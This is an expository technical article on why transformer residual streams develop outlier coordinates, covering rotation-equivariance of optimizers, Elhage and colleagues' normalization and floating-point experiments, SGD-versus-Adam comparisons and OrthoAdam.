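Optimizers are numerous, and going through them one proof at a time would be tedious. Singh gives a general criterion for rules that use only the current gradient. The setting is a model that contains a product of two matrices, $W = UV^\top$. Replacing $U$ and $V$ by $UQ$ and $VQ$, for any orthogonal $Q$, leaves the product alone, so the axes of the inner space are arbitrary. The residual stream is such an inner space, with matrices that write to it on one side and matrices that read from it on the other. (The rotation acts on columns in one case and rows in the other, but *ARO* (2026) brings them to a common form by transposing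 one kind.)

Let $G$ be the gradient of one factor, with a row for each vector in the inner space, and let $\Phi(G)$ be the update. The rule respects rotations if $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)\,Q$ for every $Q$. This holds exactly when

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

for some matrix-valued function $H$. Singh credits the underlying theorem to Villar and colleagues, who proved it in 2021.

The matrix $GG^\top$ holds the dot products between the rows of $G$, and rotations preserve dot products: $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GQQ^\top G^\top = GG^\top$. A rule that multiplies $G$ on the left by a matrix computed from $GG^\top$ therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. No other rule has this property. Any update can be split into a mixture of the gradient's rows and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. A reflection that flips only the perpendicular directions leaves $G$ unchanged, so it must also leave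 the update unchanged. But it reverses the remainder, so the remainder must be zero and the update must be some matrix times $G$. Since any two gradients with the same $GG^\top$ are rotations of each other, the rule has to mix their rows in the same way, and the mixing matrix can depend only on $GG^\top$.

With a single row, $GG^\top$ is just the squared length of the gradient, so an equivariant rule can rescale the gradient but cannot turn it. Adam's first step depends only on the current gradient, and (1, 1) is not a multiple of (3, 1), so that one step is enough to fail it. With several rows there is more freedom. Gradient descent has $H = \alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Muon without momentum has $H = \alpha\,(GG^\top)^{-1/2}$, which sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to $\alpha$. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal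 directions.)

An update rule that applies one fixed function to every entry of the gradient is independent of the choice of coordinates only if that function is multiplication by a constant. SignSGD does not meet this condition because it keeps only the sign of each entry. The first steps of RMSProp and of Lion, a newer method that takes the sign of an averaged gradient, do not meet it either.

AdaFactor depends on the choice of coordinates because its divisors come from row and column averages, and a rotation of the inner space preserves the row averages but not the column averages. For a 2-by-2 gradient with 1 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, AdaFactor's first step is ten times as long in the second row as in the first. After a 45-degree rotation, the steps in the two rows are equally long.

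For optimizers that store information from past steps, one can check how each stored quantity changes when the coordinates are rotated. Shampoo, for example, sums $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ over past steps, then multiplies the gradient on the left by an inverse fourth root of the first sum and on the right by an inverse fourth root of the second. A rotation leaves the first sum unchanged and rotates the second along with the gradient, so Shampoo does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

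Many optimizers, in idealized form, take the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, and they differ in the norm that measures size. Gradient descent uses the ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), Muon uses the largest singular value, and signSGD uses the largest absolute entry. Such an optimizer is equivariant if rotating a matrix never changes the matrix's norm. The arrow (3, 1) has length 3.16 in both sets of axes, but its largest entry is 3 in one and 2.83 in the other. The steps of size at most 1 form a ball under the ordinary length and a cube under the largest entry. Every rotation maps the ball onto itself, but only rotations that exchange or reverse the axes do the same for the cube.

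An optimizer can fail the norm test and still be rotation-equivariant, since some equivariant rules do not come from a norm. The test also covers only rotations, not other changes of coordinates. For example, doubling the weights that write to a coordinate and halving those that read from it leaves their product unchanged but changes the path SGD takes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard optimizer is equivariant to transformer reparameterization in general.

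### Nine optimizers on one problem

Singh ran nine optimizers on the problem of recovering a known 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements. A matrix of rank 3 is a sum of three matrices, each a column times a row. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, so the optimizer determines which one training finds. The table gives the average error over three runs, relative to the size of the true matrix, at each optimizer's best learning rate.

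| Optimizer | How it forms a step | Respects rotations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Nearest orthogonal matrix to the momentum | Yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | The gradient itself | Yes | 0.13 |
| Adam with one shared second moment | First moment divided by a single number | Yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | Gradient between two matrices built from past gradients | Yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | Signs of an averaged gradient | No | 0.42 |
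| signSGD with momentum | Signs of the momentum | No | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | Gradient divided entry by entry | No | 0.53 |
| AdaFactor | As RMSProp, with divisors from row and column averages | No | 0.54 |
| Adam | First moment divided entry by entry | No | 0.57 |

The two groups do not overlap, but equivariance explains only part of the gap between them. When Singh gave Adam one second moment per row of each factor, which restores equivariance but still lets step sizes differ between rows, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.46. This was about 30% of the reduction from using a single shared second moment. There were also exceptions to the grouping in longer runs on larger matrices. SignSGD with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly even though it failed the equivariance test, while Shampoo passed but did worse than Adam at four of five sizes.

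Adam's default axes were not a bad choice for this problem either. In the twelve-problem check, rotating the start changed which matrix Adam found but hardly changed its error, which averaged 0.54 with or without the rotation. Singh points out that rotation could not have changed the error on average, because the initial weights were normally distributed and so had no preferred axes.

The choice of axes affects Adam's performance when the problem lines up with them. Xie and colleagues minimized a bowl-shaped function of 1,000 weights whose steep and shallow directions ran along the coordinates. Adam reduced the loss to 0.00002 after 100 steps. When they thoroughly rotated the function, Adam only reached 0.00254, not far below the 0.00405 that AdaSGD reached regardless of rotation.

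### Rotated twins in a transformer

Singh also tested whether optimizers depend on the choice of coordinates inside attention. A head compares a query with a key through their dot product, which stays the same if both are rotated by the same matrix. Rotating $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together in every head can therefore produce a second transformer that computes the same function as the original. If both are trained on the same data in the same order, an equivariant optimizer should keep their functions identical.

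The main experiment used a two-layer model that learned addition modulo 47. After one Adam step, the twins' outputs differed by about 0.4%, more than ten thousand times the difference between two copies whose weights Singh had made slightly different by adding tiny random noise. By the end of training, the products $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determine how the heads match queries to keys, differed by 56%. With SGD, or with Adam using a shared second moment, the twins matched almost to rounding error. The twins trained with standard Adam were about equally accurate, so they had found different solutions of similar quality.

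Muon's twins also ended far apart, but so did its noisy copies. Tiny rounding differences had grown during training, and the rotation did not widen the gap. Exact equivariance is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic, so a test on a computer needs a control such as the noisy copies.

These rotations act inside the attention heads and don't affect the residual stream. Muon itself passes the test for rotations of the stream, but people usually apply it only to the inner weight matrices and use Adam for the embeddings and the output matrix, as Singh did. Both of those matrices connect directly to the stream, so the usual combination fails the test. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proposes alternatives to Adam for these two matrices that respect rotations on the stream side but only reorderings on the vocabulary side, where each row belongs to a particular token.

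### Failing the test does not predict outliers

An optimizer can depend on the choice of coordinates without making a few of them very large. The simplest case suggests that it could instead make their sizes more equal. When Adam's step in each coordinate is close to plus or minus the learning rate, all coordinates move by nearly the same amount, so the steps point roughly along diagonals. A vector with equal numbers of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, well below the value of about 3 for a random direction.

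In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett study a case where training does end on a diagonal. They trained a small network to separate one cluster of points in the plane from two others, for which the best boundary is curved. Gradient descent learned a straight line, which turned with the data when the researchers rotated it. Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best one, but only when the clusters lined up with the axes. After a rotation of less than six degrees, it learned a straight line that was worse than gradient descent's.

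A matching result has been proved for sign descent, which is Adam without running averages. If the clusters are distinct enough for the angle of the data, the gradient for each hidden neuron's two incoming weights always has the same pair of signs, so every step adds the same multiple of (1, 1). All the neurons' weights end up along that diagonal, and the boundary is the same line whatever the angle of the data. Here a coordinate-wise optimizer depends strongly on the axes but spreads each weight vector evenly over them, so no coordinate is an outlier. The large coordinates in transformers therefore require a further mechanism that makes step sizes or gradients unequal.

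### What passing the test rules out

*On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) combines an optimizer's equivariance with the distribution of the initial weights. SGD is equivariant to rotations, so runs that start at $\theta_0$ and $R\theta_0$ end at $\theta_T$ and $R\theta_T$. If the initial weights are independent normal values with equal variance within each matrix, the two starting points are equally likely. All rotated copies of a trained model are then equally likely outcomes, so training favours no axis on average over runs.

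If a residual stream has the full symmetry, the stream vector $x$ of a given token in the trained model is as likely to be $Rx$ as $x$ for any rotation $R$. Its direction is therefore uniformly random, so its kurtosis is close to 3 even in a single run. In a stream of 1,000 coordinates, the chance that one of them reaches 30 while the rest have a typical size of 1 is less than one in $10^{130}$.

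The argument holds only if the rest of the training setup does not depend on the coordinates either. Initial weights drawn from a uniform distribution, a common default, are not rotation-symmetric. A separate normalization gain for each coordinate and floating-point rounding also depend on the coordinates. If a transformer trained with plain SGD had unusually large values in single coordinates, the cause would have to be among these three.

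## Ruling out normalization and floating-point precision

In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested whether normalization or floating-point arithmetic caused the large values in a small language model's residual stream. Neither could explain them, so the researchers came to suspect the Adam optimizer.

### The model and its outliers

The model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. It wasn't obvious that this was large enough. In *llm int8 and emergent features*, a blog post about the *LLM.int8()* results, Dettmers (2022) described outliers in models of 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters as unstable. They could move to other coordinates between batches of text or between layers.

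Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found many coordinates with large values. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through the model, and in a typical layer between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. The number grew with depth. This count is lenient, since a coordinate qualifies with one large value among 131,072 tokens, so their main measure was kurtosis, which was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates. *Residual Streams*, an undated blog post, repeats the measurement on the public models GPT-2 and RoBERTa and reports high kurtosis there too, even in the embeddings, before any layer has added to the stream.

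### Normalization with a single gain

LayerNorm's per-coordinate gains are a more plausible source of the privileged basis than its mean subtraction, the only other step that depends on the choice of coordinates. If training lowered the gain on coordinate 7, for example, that coordinate could grow very large in the residual stream without dominating the input to the next block.

Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm's mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains by training a model with RMSNorm and a single gain for all coordinates. If LayerNorm were the only cause of the outliers, the kurtosis should have fallen to about 3. It stayed about as high as before, if anything slightly higher. The RMSNorm model performed as well as the original, so poor training can't account for the result.

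Separate gains are therefore not necessary for outliers, although they could still make outliers worse. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found some evidence of this in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. Among the models they trained, those that lost more accuracy when rounded to 8 bits generally had more widely varying gains. But in OPT-6B, one of Meta's openly released models, every gain was exactly 1, and rounding the inputs to one of its attention blocks still produced an error 27.7 times as large as in their own model of similar size. OPT-6B is thirty times as large as the single-gain model, but it is a less complete test because it still subtracts the mean.

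### The floating-point hypothesis

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Alex Silverstein had suggested that the outliers come from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A floating-point number has a fraction with a fixed number of bits and an exponent that sets its scale, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Of the two common 16-bit formats, fp16 has 10 bits for the fraction and bf16 has 7 (*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, 2025).

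Suppose a coordinate holds 60 and a block adds 0.1 to it. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so the result rounds back to 60. In fp16 the gap is about 0.03, and the result is 60.09375. If the 60 and the 0.1 were in separate coordinates, both would survive almost unchanged. A model might therefore lose less information by keeping its large features on their own coordinates, and training might favour that arrangement. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists floating-point numbers alongside Adam as things that make the standard axes slightly special.

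If the trained model depended on this separation, rotating its stream should make its predictions worse, because a rotation mixes large and small features in every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues drew random rotations and multiplied them into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. They used the model with a single gain because a rotation leaves that model's function unchanged in exact arithmetic, so any change in its loss would have to come from rounding.

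On average, the rotations raised the loss by a tiny amount. The original loss was about 3.02 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), or a perplexity of about 20. Training the same model from a different random initialization changed the loss much more than rotating it did.

A rough calculation shows why the effect might be so small. In a stream with one coordinate at 60 and the other 1,279 at about 1, a random rotation spreads the 60 over all the coordinates and raises their typical size from 1 to about 1.95. The gaps between floating-point numbers double each time the numbers double, so the ordinary features lose roughly one bit of precision. Keeping the 60 on its own coordinate would avoid little more than that loss.

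This experiment covers only the forward pass of a trained model. Training also involves computing gradients, whose entries can differ by many orders of magnitude. Rounding during training could have favoured the standard axes and produced outliers that remained even after the model no longer needed them.

### Training with rotations built in

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with random rotations built into them. They drew the rotations at the start, kept them fixed, and applied them to the activations whenever a block read from or wrote to the stream. If $f_k$ is the $k$-th attention or MLP block together with its normalization, the updates to the stream are

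$$\text{shared rotation:}\quad x \leftarrow x + R^\top f_k(Rx), \qquad\qquad \text{independent rotations:}\quad x \leftarrow x + S_k^\top f_k(R_k x).$$

The shared-rotation model uses the same $R$ everywhere, so all its blocks work in one set of axes and the stream between them uses another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two blocks share axes. Neither change limits what the model can learn, because the weights next to a rotation can always undo it.

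They measured kurtosis both in the residual stream and after the rotation at the entrance to each MLP block, where the activations are in the coordinates that the block's weights use.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis at the MLP's entrance |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without rotation |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

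The shared-rotation result is easier to interpret after a change of variables. Let $u = Rx$ be the stream as the blocks receive it. Multiplying the update by $R$ gives

$$u \leftarrow u + f_k(u),$$

which is the update of an ordinary transformer. If the embedding and the output matrix use the same rotation, the gradient of every weight is also the same as in an ordinary transformer, and so is every step that Adam takes. In exact arithmetic, the two training runs would be identical except that one stores $u$ and the other stores $R^\top u$. On a real computer, they can differ because the additions to the stream are rounded along different axes.

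If that rounding caused the outliers, they should have appeared along the stream's own coordinates, but they appeared in the blocks' coordinates instead. The weights also use the blocks' coordinates. A matrix that reads from the stream multiplies $Rx$, so its seventh column holds the weights for coordinate 7 of $Rx$, not of $x$. Adam keeps a separate second moment for each of those weights. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the alignment comes more from computation inside the layers than from how the stream represents information, and considered the result strong evidence against the floating-point hypothesis.

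The result doesn't rule out every kind of rounding, however. The computer also rounds the inputs to each block and the gradients of its weights, in the same coordinates that Adam uses. Elhage and colleagues call their case against numerical precision strong but "not completely airtight".

A later experiment makes this remaining possibility less likely. Ahmadian and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models in fp16 and bf16, keeping the stored weights in 32 bits. Converting the activations in one attention block to 8 bits produced 6.9 times as much error in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model. If lost precision caused outliers, the bf16 model should have had the larger error, because bf16 has three fewer fraction bits and so rounds eight times as coarsely.

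Ahmadian and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from range. The exponent has 5 bits in fp16 and 8 in bf16, so very small numbers are more likely to become zero in fp16. The number format may therefore affect how severe outliers become, but in the opposite direction to what Nanda and Silverstein's idea implies. The evidence is somewhat indirect. The usual threshold of 6 was too high to identify outlier dimensions across these models, so the comparison relies on conversion error and the spread of the activations.

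### Why the layers need shared axes

In the independent-rotations model, the optimizer still updated each block's weights separately along that block's own fixed axes, but the kurtosis at the input to the MLP blocks was only slightly above 3. Whatever creates the alignment apparently has only a small effect within one block. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large outliers arise when all the layers share a basis and jointly produce them.

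The residual stream is a sum, so small contributions to the same coordinate add up. If a model has 24 blocks and each adds 2 to coordinate 7, the total is 48. If each block instead adds 2 along its own randomly chosen axis, the 24 contributions are nearly perpendicular and their sum has a length of only about 9.8. In the coordinates of any other block, that length is spread over 1,280 entries, with about 0.27 in each, so no block receives an unusually large value in any one coordinate.

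Blocks can still influence each other a little, which may be why some excess kurtosis remained. The gradient that reaches an earlier block has passed through the weights of the later ones, so the earlier block can learn to write along a direction that is an axis for a later block. But it would have to do this separately for each later block, whereas in an ordinary transformer one large coordinate is available to all of them.

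Dettmers's observations of larger models fit this explanation. He reports that about 60% of layers had their outliers in the same coordinate in models of 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and that all layers did from about 6.7 billion. The outliers' magnitude also rose quickly around that size, from about 15 at 6 billion parameters to about 60 at 13 billion. He warns that these findings are less robust than those in *LLM.int8()*. The alignment between layers could also be a result of larger outliers as well as a cause.

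He also advises against generalizing from models below 6.7 billion parameters to those above. Elhage and colleagues studied a model far below that size, so although their experiments explain why its outliers line up with coordinates, other factors may also contribute in large models.

### The outliers were not needed for performance

Both models with built-in rotations learned as well as the ordinary one. Their training losses differed slightly at first, but within about a billion tokens the differences were no larger than Elhage and colleagues would expect from noise. This is unsurprising for the shared-rotation model, which is nearly the ordinary model in different coordinates. But the independent-rotations model had almost no outliers and its loss was still no worse, so the researchers concluded that the alignment is a side effect of training and not something transformers need.

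The independent-rotations model was just as good, even though its blocks had no common coordinate to reserve for large values. This is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's proposal that transformers reserve certain coordinates for very large values so that every layer can use them to suppress irrelevant features. For example, if a coordinate is always near −60, a positive weight on it pushes a neuron's input far below zero, and the nonlinear function then turns the neuron off.

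The proposal could survive in a weaker form. The model might still have had a very large value along some direction in the stream, and each block could have learned which direction that was. Kurtosis wouldn't reveal such a value if the direction were spread over many coordinates. So the experiment shows only that a model can do without large values in individual coordinates. It also doesn't show that outliers can be safely deleted from a finished model. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted them from RoBERTa, its loss rose sharply. A model that develops outliers during training can depend on them even if it would have learned equally well without them.

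Some independent evidence suggests that transformers tolerate rotations of the stream during training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes 125-million-parameter models with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the network. The models reached the same quality in 25 runs with 13 different rotations. The comparison is loose because the training objective also included a term that shaped the stream's geometry.

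Rotating all of a model's parameters together makes Adam train less well, as Xie and colleagues also found with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Their rotation mixed weights from different parts of the network, while the independent rotations affected only the stream side of each matrix. Adam's separate step sizes therefore seem to help training, but the benefit apparently doesn't require all the blocks to use the same stream axes.

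### A conclusion by elimination

Elhage and colleagues had apparently ruled out normalization and rounding, and Adam was the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent operation that they knew of. Adam was also consistent with the rotation experiments, since its per-weight scaling depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its weights. But they had not trained a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

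The same tests would not have ruled out other causes tied to the coordinates of the weights. One example is uniformly distributed initial weights, which the rotations left in the same coordinates as Adam's updates. Separating Adam's effect from such alternatives requires changing only the optimizer. Caples and Neuhaus later did this by replacing Adam with SGD, and Kaul and colleagues did it by having Adam compute its running averages in rotated coordinates.

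## Training the same model with SGD instead of Adam

The most direct test of Adam's role is to train the same model with SGD until it predicts text about as well as the one trained with Adam. SGD usually trains transformers slowly, but researchers have done this with small language models, and the outliers almost disappeared.

### A 12-million-parameter model

In 2024, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories in English. With Adam, the model took under 15 minutes on one H100 graphics card to learn to write coherent stories. Its excess kurtosis rose to above 100 by the end of training.

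When trained using SGD with momentum, the same model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss as the Adam model, and its excess kurtosis stayed at about 0 throughout training. Since the two models had the same loss, poor training can't explain the SGD model's lack of outliers.

This result is good evidence that this model did not need outliers and that they appeared only with Adam. Caples and Neuhaus consider it conclusive evidence that Adam is the main cause of the privileged basis, but Adam differs from SGD with momentum in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

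### Momentum and the second moment

Adam combines momentum with division by the second moment. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 130 million parameters on web text, using four optimizers that apply both operations, either one alone, or neither. All the models used RMSNorm with a single gain, so per-dimension gains could not have contributed to the differences between them.

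The models also used a modified form of attention. Ordinary softmax attention gives each head weights that sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something, and it often attends to the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator. If $s_j$ is the match between the current token's query and token $j$'s key, the weight on token $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

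and a head can now give almost no weight to any token. In an otherwise unchanged model trained with Adam, this reduced the share of cases in which the first token received the most attention from 31% to 2%. Kurtosis hardly changed, falling from 264 to 245, so most of the outliers in these models did not depend on attention sinks.

| Optimizer | Averages gradients | Divides by second moment | Steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest absolute value |
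|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | Yes | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | No | No | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

Kaul and colleagues attribute the outliers to the running averages of both moments, but their results point mainly to the second moment. Adam and RMSProp, which both divide by it, produced large outliers, while SGD with momentum did not. Momentum may strengthen the effect, since Adam's kurtosis was twice RMSProp's.

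The run using SGD with momentum is the most useful comparison because its perplexity was slightly better than Adam's, though it took eight times as many steps. (According to the paper's text, Adam had the lowest perplexity, but in its table SGD with momentum did.) The model trained using SGD without momentum predicted text noticeably worse, so its low kurtosis would be weak evidence by itself.

The kurtosis of 5.0 with SGD is somewhat higher than the 3, give or take about 0.2, expected of a random direction in 768 coordinates. Another part of training that depends on the coordinates, such as rounding, may therefore have had a small effect, but it would explain very little of the kurtosis of 140 with Adam.

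The largest absolute values suggest that SGD did more than rotate the same long vectors away from the axes. A random rotation of a vector with one coordinate at 432 would reduce its largest coordinate to about 50, but the largest values in the SGD models averaged 17.8 and 13.1. This comparison is less reliable than the kurtosis comparison because the scale of the stream is largely arbitrary in a Pre-Norm model.

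### A task on which SGD is not slow

He and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal training by choosing a task on which SGD learns as fast as Adam. They trained a residual network with 15 million parameters to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The network resembled a transformer with MLP blocks but no attention, and it had six layers and a residual stream of 1,024 coordinates. They used each optimizer for 200 passes through the data, with the same batch size and the same shape of learning-rate schedule.

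With Adam, kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers. With SGD, it fell during training in the Pre-Norm version of the network. He and colleagues also trained versions without normalization, which had lower kurtosis under either optimizer, but Adam's was always higher than SGD's. (These figures use their measure based on root-mean-square values, which has a minimum of 1.)

This comparison removes the difference in training length, but its outliers are mild, and they appeared in the residual stream only after the researchers preprocessed the images to remove correlations between pixels. The task seems to be part of the reason the outliers are mild. When He and colleagues trained a vision transformer with AdamW, its kurtosis, averaged over layers, peaked at only about 20 and then fell sharply, while language models of similar size reached much higher values. The result shows that the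 difference between the optimizers extends beyond transformers, but it is weaker evidence about the very large coordinates in language models.

### Long vectors at the first token

Kaul and colleagues' modified attention removed most attention sinks, so their comparison can't show how SGD affects the massive activations that accompany sinks in ordinary models. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in a three-layer transformer with standard softmax attention.

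The training task is artificial and has a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each sequence starts with a special marker, and each later character usually depends only on the one before it, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before that trigger. Attention helps only with the copying. For the other predictions, the attention heads learn to attend to the starting marker.

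With Adam, the length of the marker's residual stream vector grew linearly during training. With SGD, the vector did not become unusually long, although the attention sinks remained. Replacing softmax with a function that doesn't force the attention weights to sum to 1 also removed the long vectors, even with Adam. The long vectors therefore seem to require both Adam and softmax in this model. The first token's vector also grew linearly during the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model, which suggests that the small model reflects some of what happens in large ones.

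Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Training keeps pushing the marker's vector in the same direction, but normalization makes the gradient shrink as the vector grows. Suppose the vector is $m$ times a fixed direction plus a small remainder. After normalization, the remainder's share is about $1/m$, and increasing $m$ changes that share at a rate of about $1/m^2$, so the gradient on $m$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/m^2$. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, SGD needs about a thousand times as many steps to make the vector ten times as long. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, so its steps stay roughly the same size and it needs only about ten times as many.

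This explanation concerns a vector's length, not its alignment with a coordinate. An optimizer that keeps one second moment per vector, as Ling and colleagues' version of Adam does, should also keep taking steps of constant size, but its steps would not be biased toward any axis. Adam may thus contribute to massive activations both by making certain vectors very long and by concentrating their length in a few coordinates, and replacing it with SGD removes both effects at once.

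### What else changes with the optimizer

Changing the optimizer also changes the number of steps, the learning rate, the size of the updates and the solution that training finds. Any of these could affect the outliers.

The number of training steps is the easiest explanation to rule out. Kaul et al. also trained the same architecture with Adam for 320,000 steps, as many as the SGD runs. The resulting model had a perplexity of 22.7 and a kurtosis of 175 at the first token and 144 at the others. SGD with momentum therefore falls between the short and long Adam runs in perplexity, yet both Adam runs had a kurtosis of at least 140. Neither training length nor model quality can explain such a large difference in kurtosis between Adam and SGD. He et al. also varied the number of steps, by training on the same billion tokens of code with different batch sizes, and AdamW produced outliers in every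 case.

Learning rates are harder to compare because the two optimizers use them differently. Kaul and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.2 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, but SGD's steps may have been shorter. If the gradient over all 130 million weights has length 1, an SGD step has length 0.2, or up to 2 with a momentum of 0.9 and a steady gradient. An Adam step that moves every weight by 0.001 has length of about 11. Step size affects outliers. When He and colleagues reduced Adam's peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in one set of models, the outliers shrank and the models learned just as fast.

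The equivariance proof partly addresses this concern. It holds at any learning rate, so tuning SGD differently should not have produced aligned outliers. But the proof doesn't show which property of Adam produces them. Adam's larger steps might be needed as well as its separate treatment of each coordinate.

The two models may also have reached different solutions even though their losses match. Adam might tend to find solutions in which one direction dominates the stream, while SGD finds ones that spread activity more evenly. A better control would keep Adam's updates as similar as possible and change only the coordinates in which it computes them, as Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam does.

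In the SGD experiments, these particular models had large outliers with Adam and almost none with SGD. This doesn't show that Adam alone is enough to produce large outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports much smaller activations in models trained with Adam after changes to their architecture.

### Whether the result holds in larger models

The largest language model in these comparisons has 130 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the size at which Dettmers and colleagues found outliers in every layer. Apparently no one has published outlier measurements for a larger language model trained with SGD. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make activations easier to round, still cites the 2024 finding that small models have high kurtosis when trained with Adam and low kurtosis when trained with SGD.

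Training a large model for 8 or 16 times as long would be very expensive, but recent work suggests that much of this expense comes from using large batches. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million active parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences, tuning each optimizer separately at each size. With a batch of one sequence, SGD without momentum reached a loss similar to those of Adam, AdaFactor and Muon. The gap widened as the batches grew. They report that their findings hold in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

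*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) likewise finds that SGD's performance approaches Adam's as batches get smaller and can even exceed it. But at a batch size of 1,024, the best SGD run for a 50-million-parameter transformer in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) ended with a loss about 8% higher than Adam's. The gap was about 10% in a convolutional language model without attention, so SGD's disadvantage is not specific to transformers. Kaul and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences, which may explain why their SGD runs needed so much extra training.

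None of these three studies was designed to measure outliers, but small batches would make a larger test feasible. One could train a billion-parameter model with each optimizer on the same tokens, for the same number of steps and to about the same loss, and compare the two models' kurtosis. The Adam run would also need to be checked for outliers, because Marek and colleagues made the second moment decay much more slowly at small batch sizes. They set $\beta_2$ to 0.9999 at a batch size of one, while language models usually use values between 0.95 and 0.98.

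The equivariance argument doesn't depend on model size, which is good reason to expect SGD to leave no aligned outliers in a large model with a single normalization gain. This is less certain for models with a separate gain for each coordinate. Kaul and colleagues found that switching to separate gains raised kurtosis from 140 to 230 in an Adam-trained model, but their SGD runs used only a single gain. A larger test should therefore include both kinds of normalization.

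### Switching from Adam to SGD

SGD probably wouldn't remove outliers that Adam had already created. Because of the rotation symmetry, rotating the whole stream to move a large value off its coordinate doesn't change the loss. The gradient therefore has no component in the direction of such a rotation. This is true for every batch, so gradient noise doesn't push the model that way either.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss depends only on the length of the weight vector and is lowest at length 4. From length 5, SGD shortens the vector without turning it, because the gradient points along the vector. If Adam has left the weights at (5, 0), SGD moves them to (4, 0), and the second weight stays at zero. If the weights start at (3, 4), which has the same length and the same loss, SGD moves them to (2.4, 3.2), and both stay nonzero.

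In a real transformer, SGD could still shrink an outlier if a smaller value improved the predictions, and weight decay could shrink the weights that produce it. Further training could also rotate the large vector relative to others. But none of these changes would specifically target values aligned with a coordinate axis. If outliers persisted after a switch from Adam to SGD, their persistence would not be evidence against Adam having originally caused them.

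The reverse switch, from SGD to Adam, would be a better test. If a model learned to predict text well with SGD and developed outliers only after changing to Adam, the outliers could not be left over from early training, when the weights were still close to random.

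## Running Adam in rotated coordinates

Adam and SGD differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference causes the outliers. A sharper test keeps Adam and changes only the axes in which it computes its step sizes. The outliers should disappear if they come from the match between those axes and the model's coordinates, but remain if they come from large or adaptive steps in general.

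Kaul and colleagues ran this test with OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that works in randomly rotated coordinates. Bobby He and colleagues ran a similar test with SOAP, an optimizer that learns its rotations from the gradients. Both optimizers greatly reduced outliers, but OrthoAdam had its full effect only in models with a modified softmax and a single normalization gain.

### How OrthoAdam works

Before training, OrthoAdam draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each weight matrix and keeps it fixed. Each training step goes as follows, where $g_t$ is the gradient for one weight matrix, flattened into a vector.

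1. Rotate the gradient: $\bar g_t = Q g_t$.
2. Update Adam's two running averages using $\bar g_t$ and its entry-by-entry square.
3. Compute Adam's usual step from these averages, $\bar s_t = \hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$.
4. Rotate the step back and apply it: $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,Q^\top \bar s_t$.

The result is the same as running ordinary Adam on the rotated weights $\tilde\theta = Q\theta$. The gradient with respect to $\tilde\theta$ is $Qg_t$, and multiplying Adam's update of $\tilde\theta$ by $Q^\top$ gives step 4. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) gives this derivation for any fixed rotation. Elhage and colleagues put their rotations into the model itself, whereas OrthoAdam leaves the model's computation unchanged and needs the rotations only during training.

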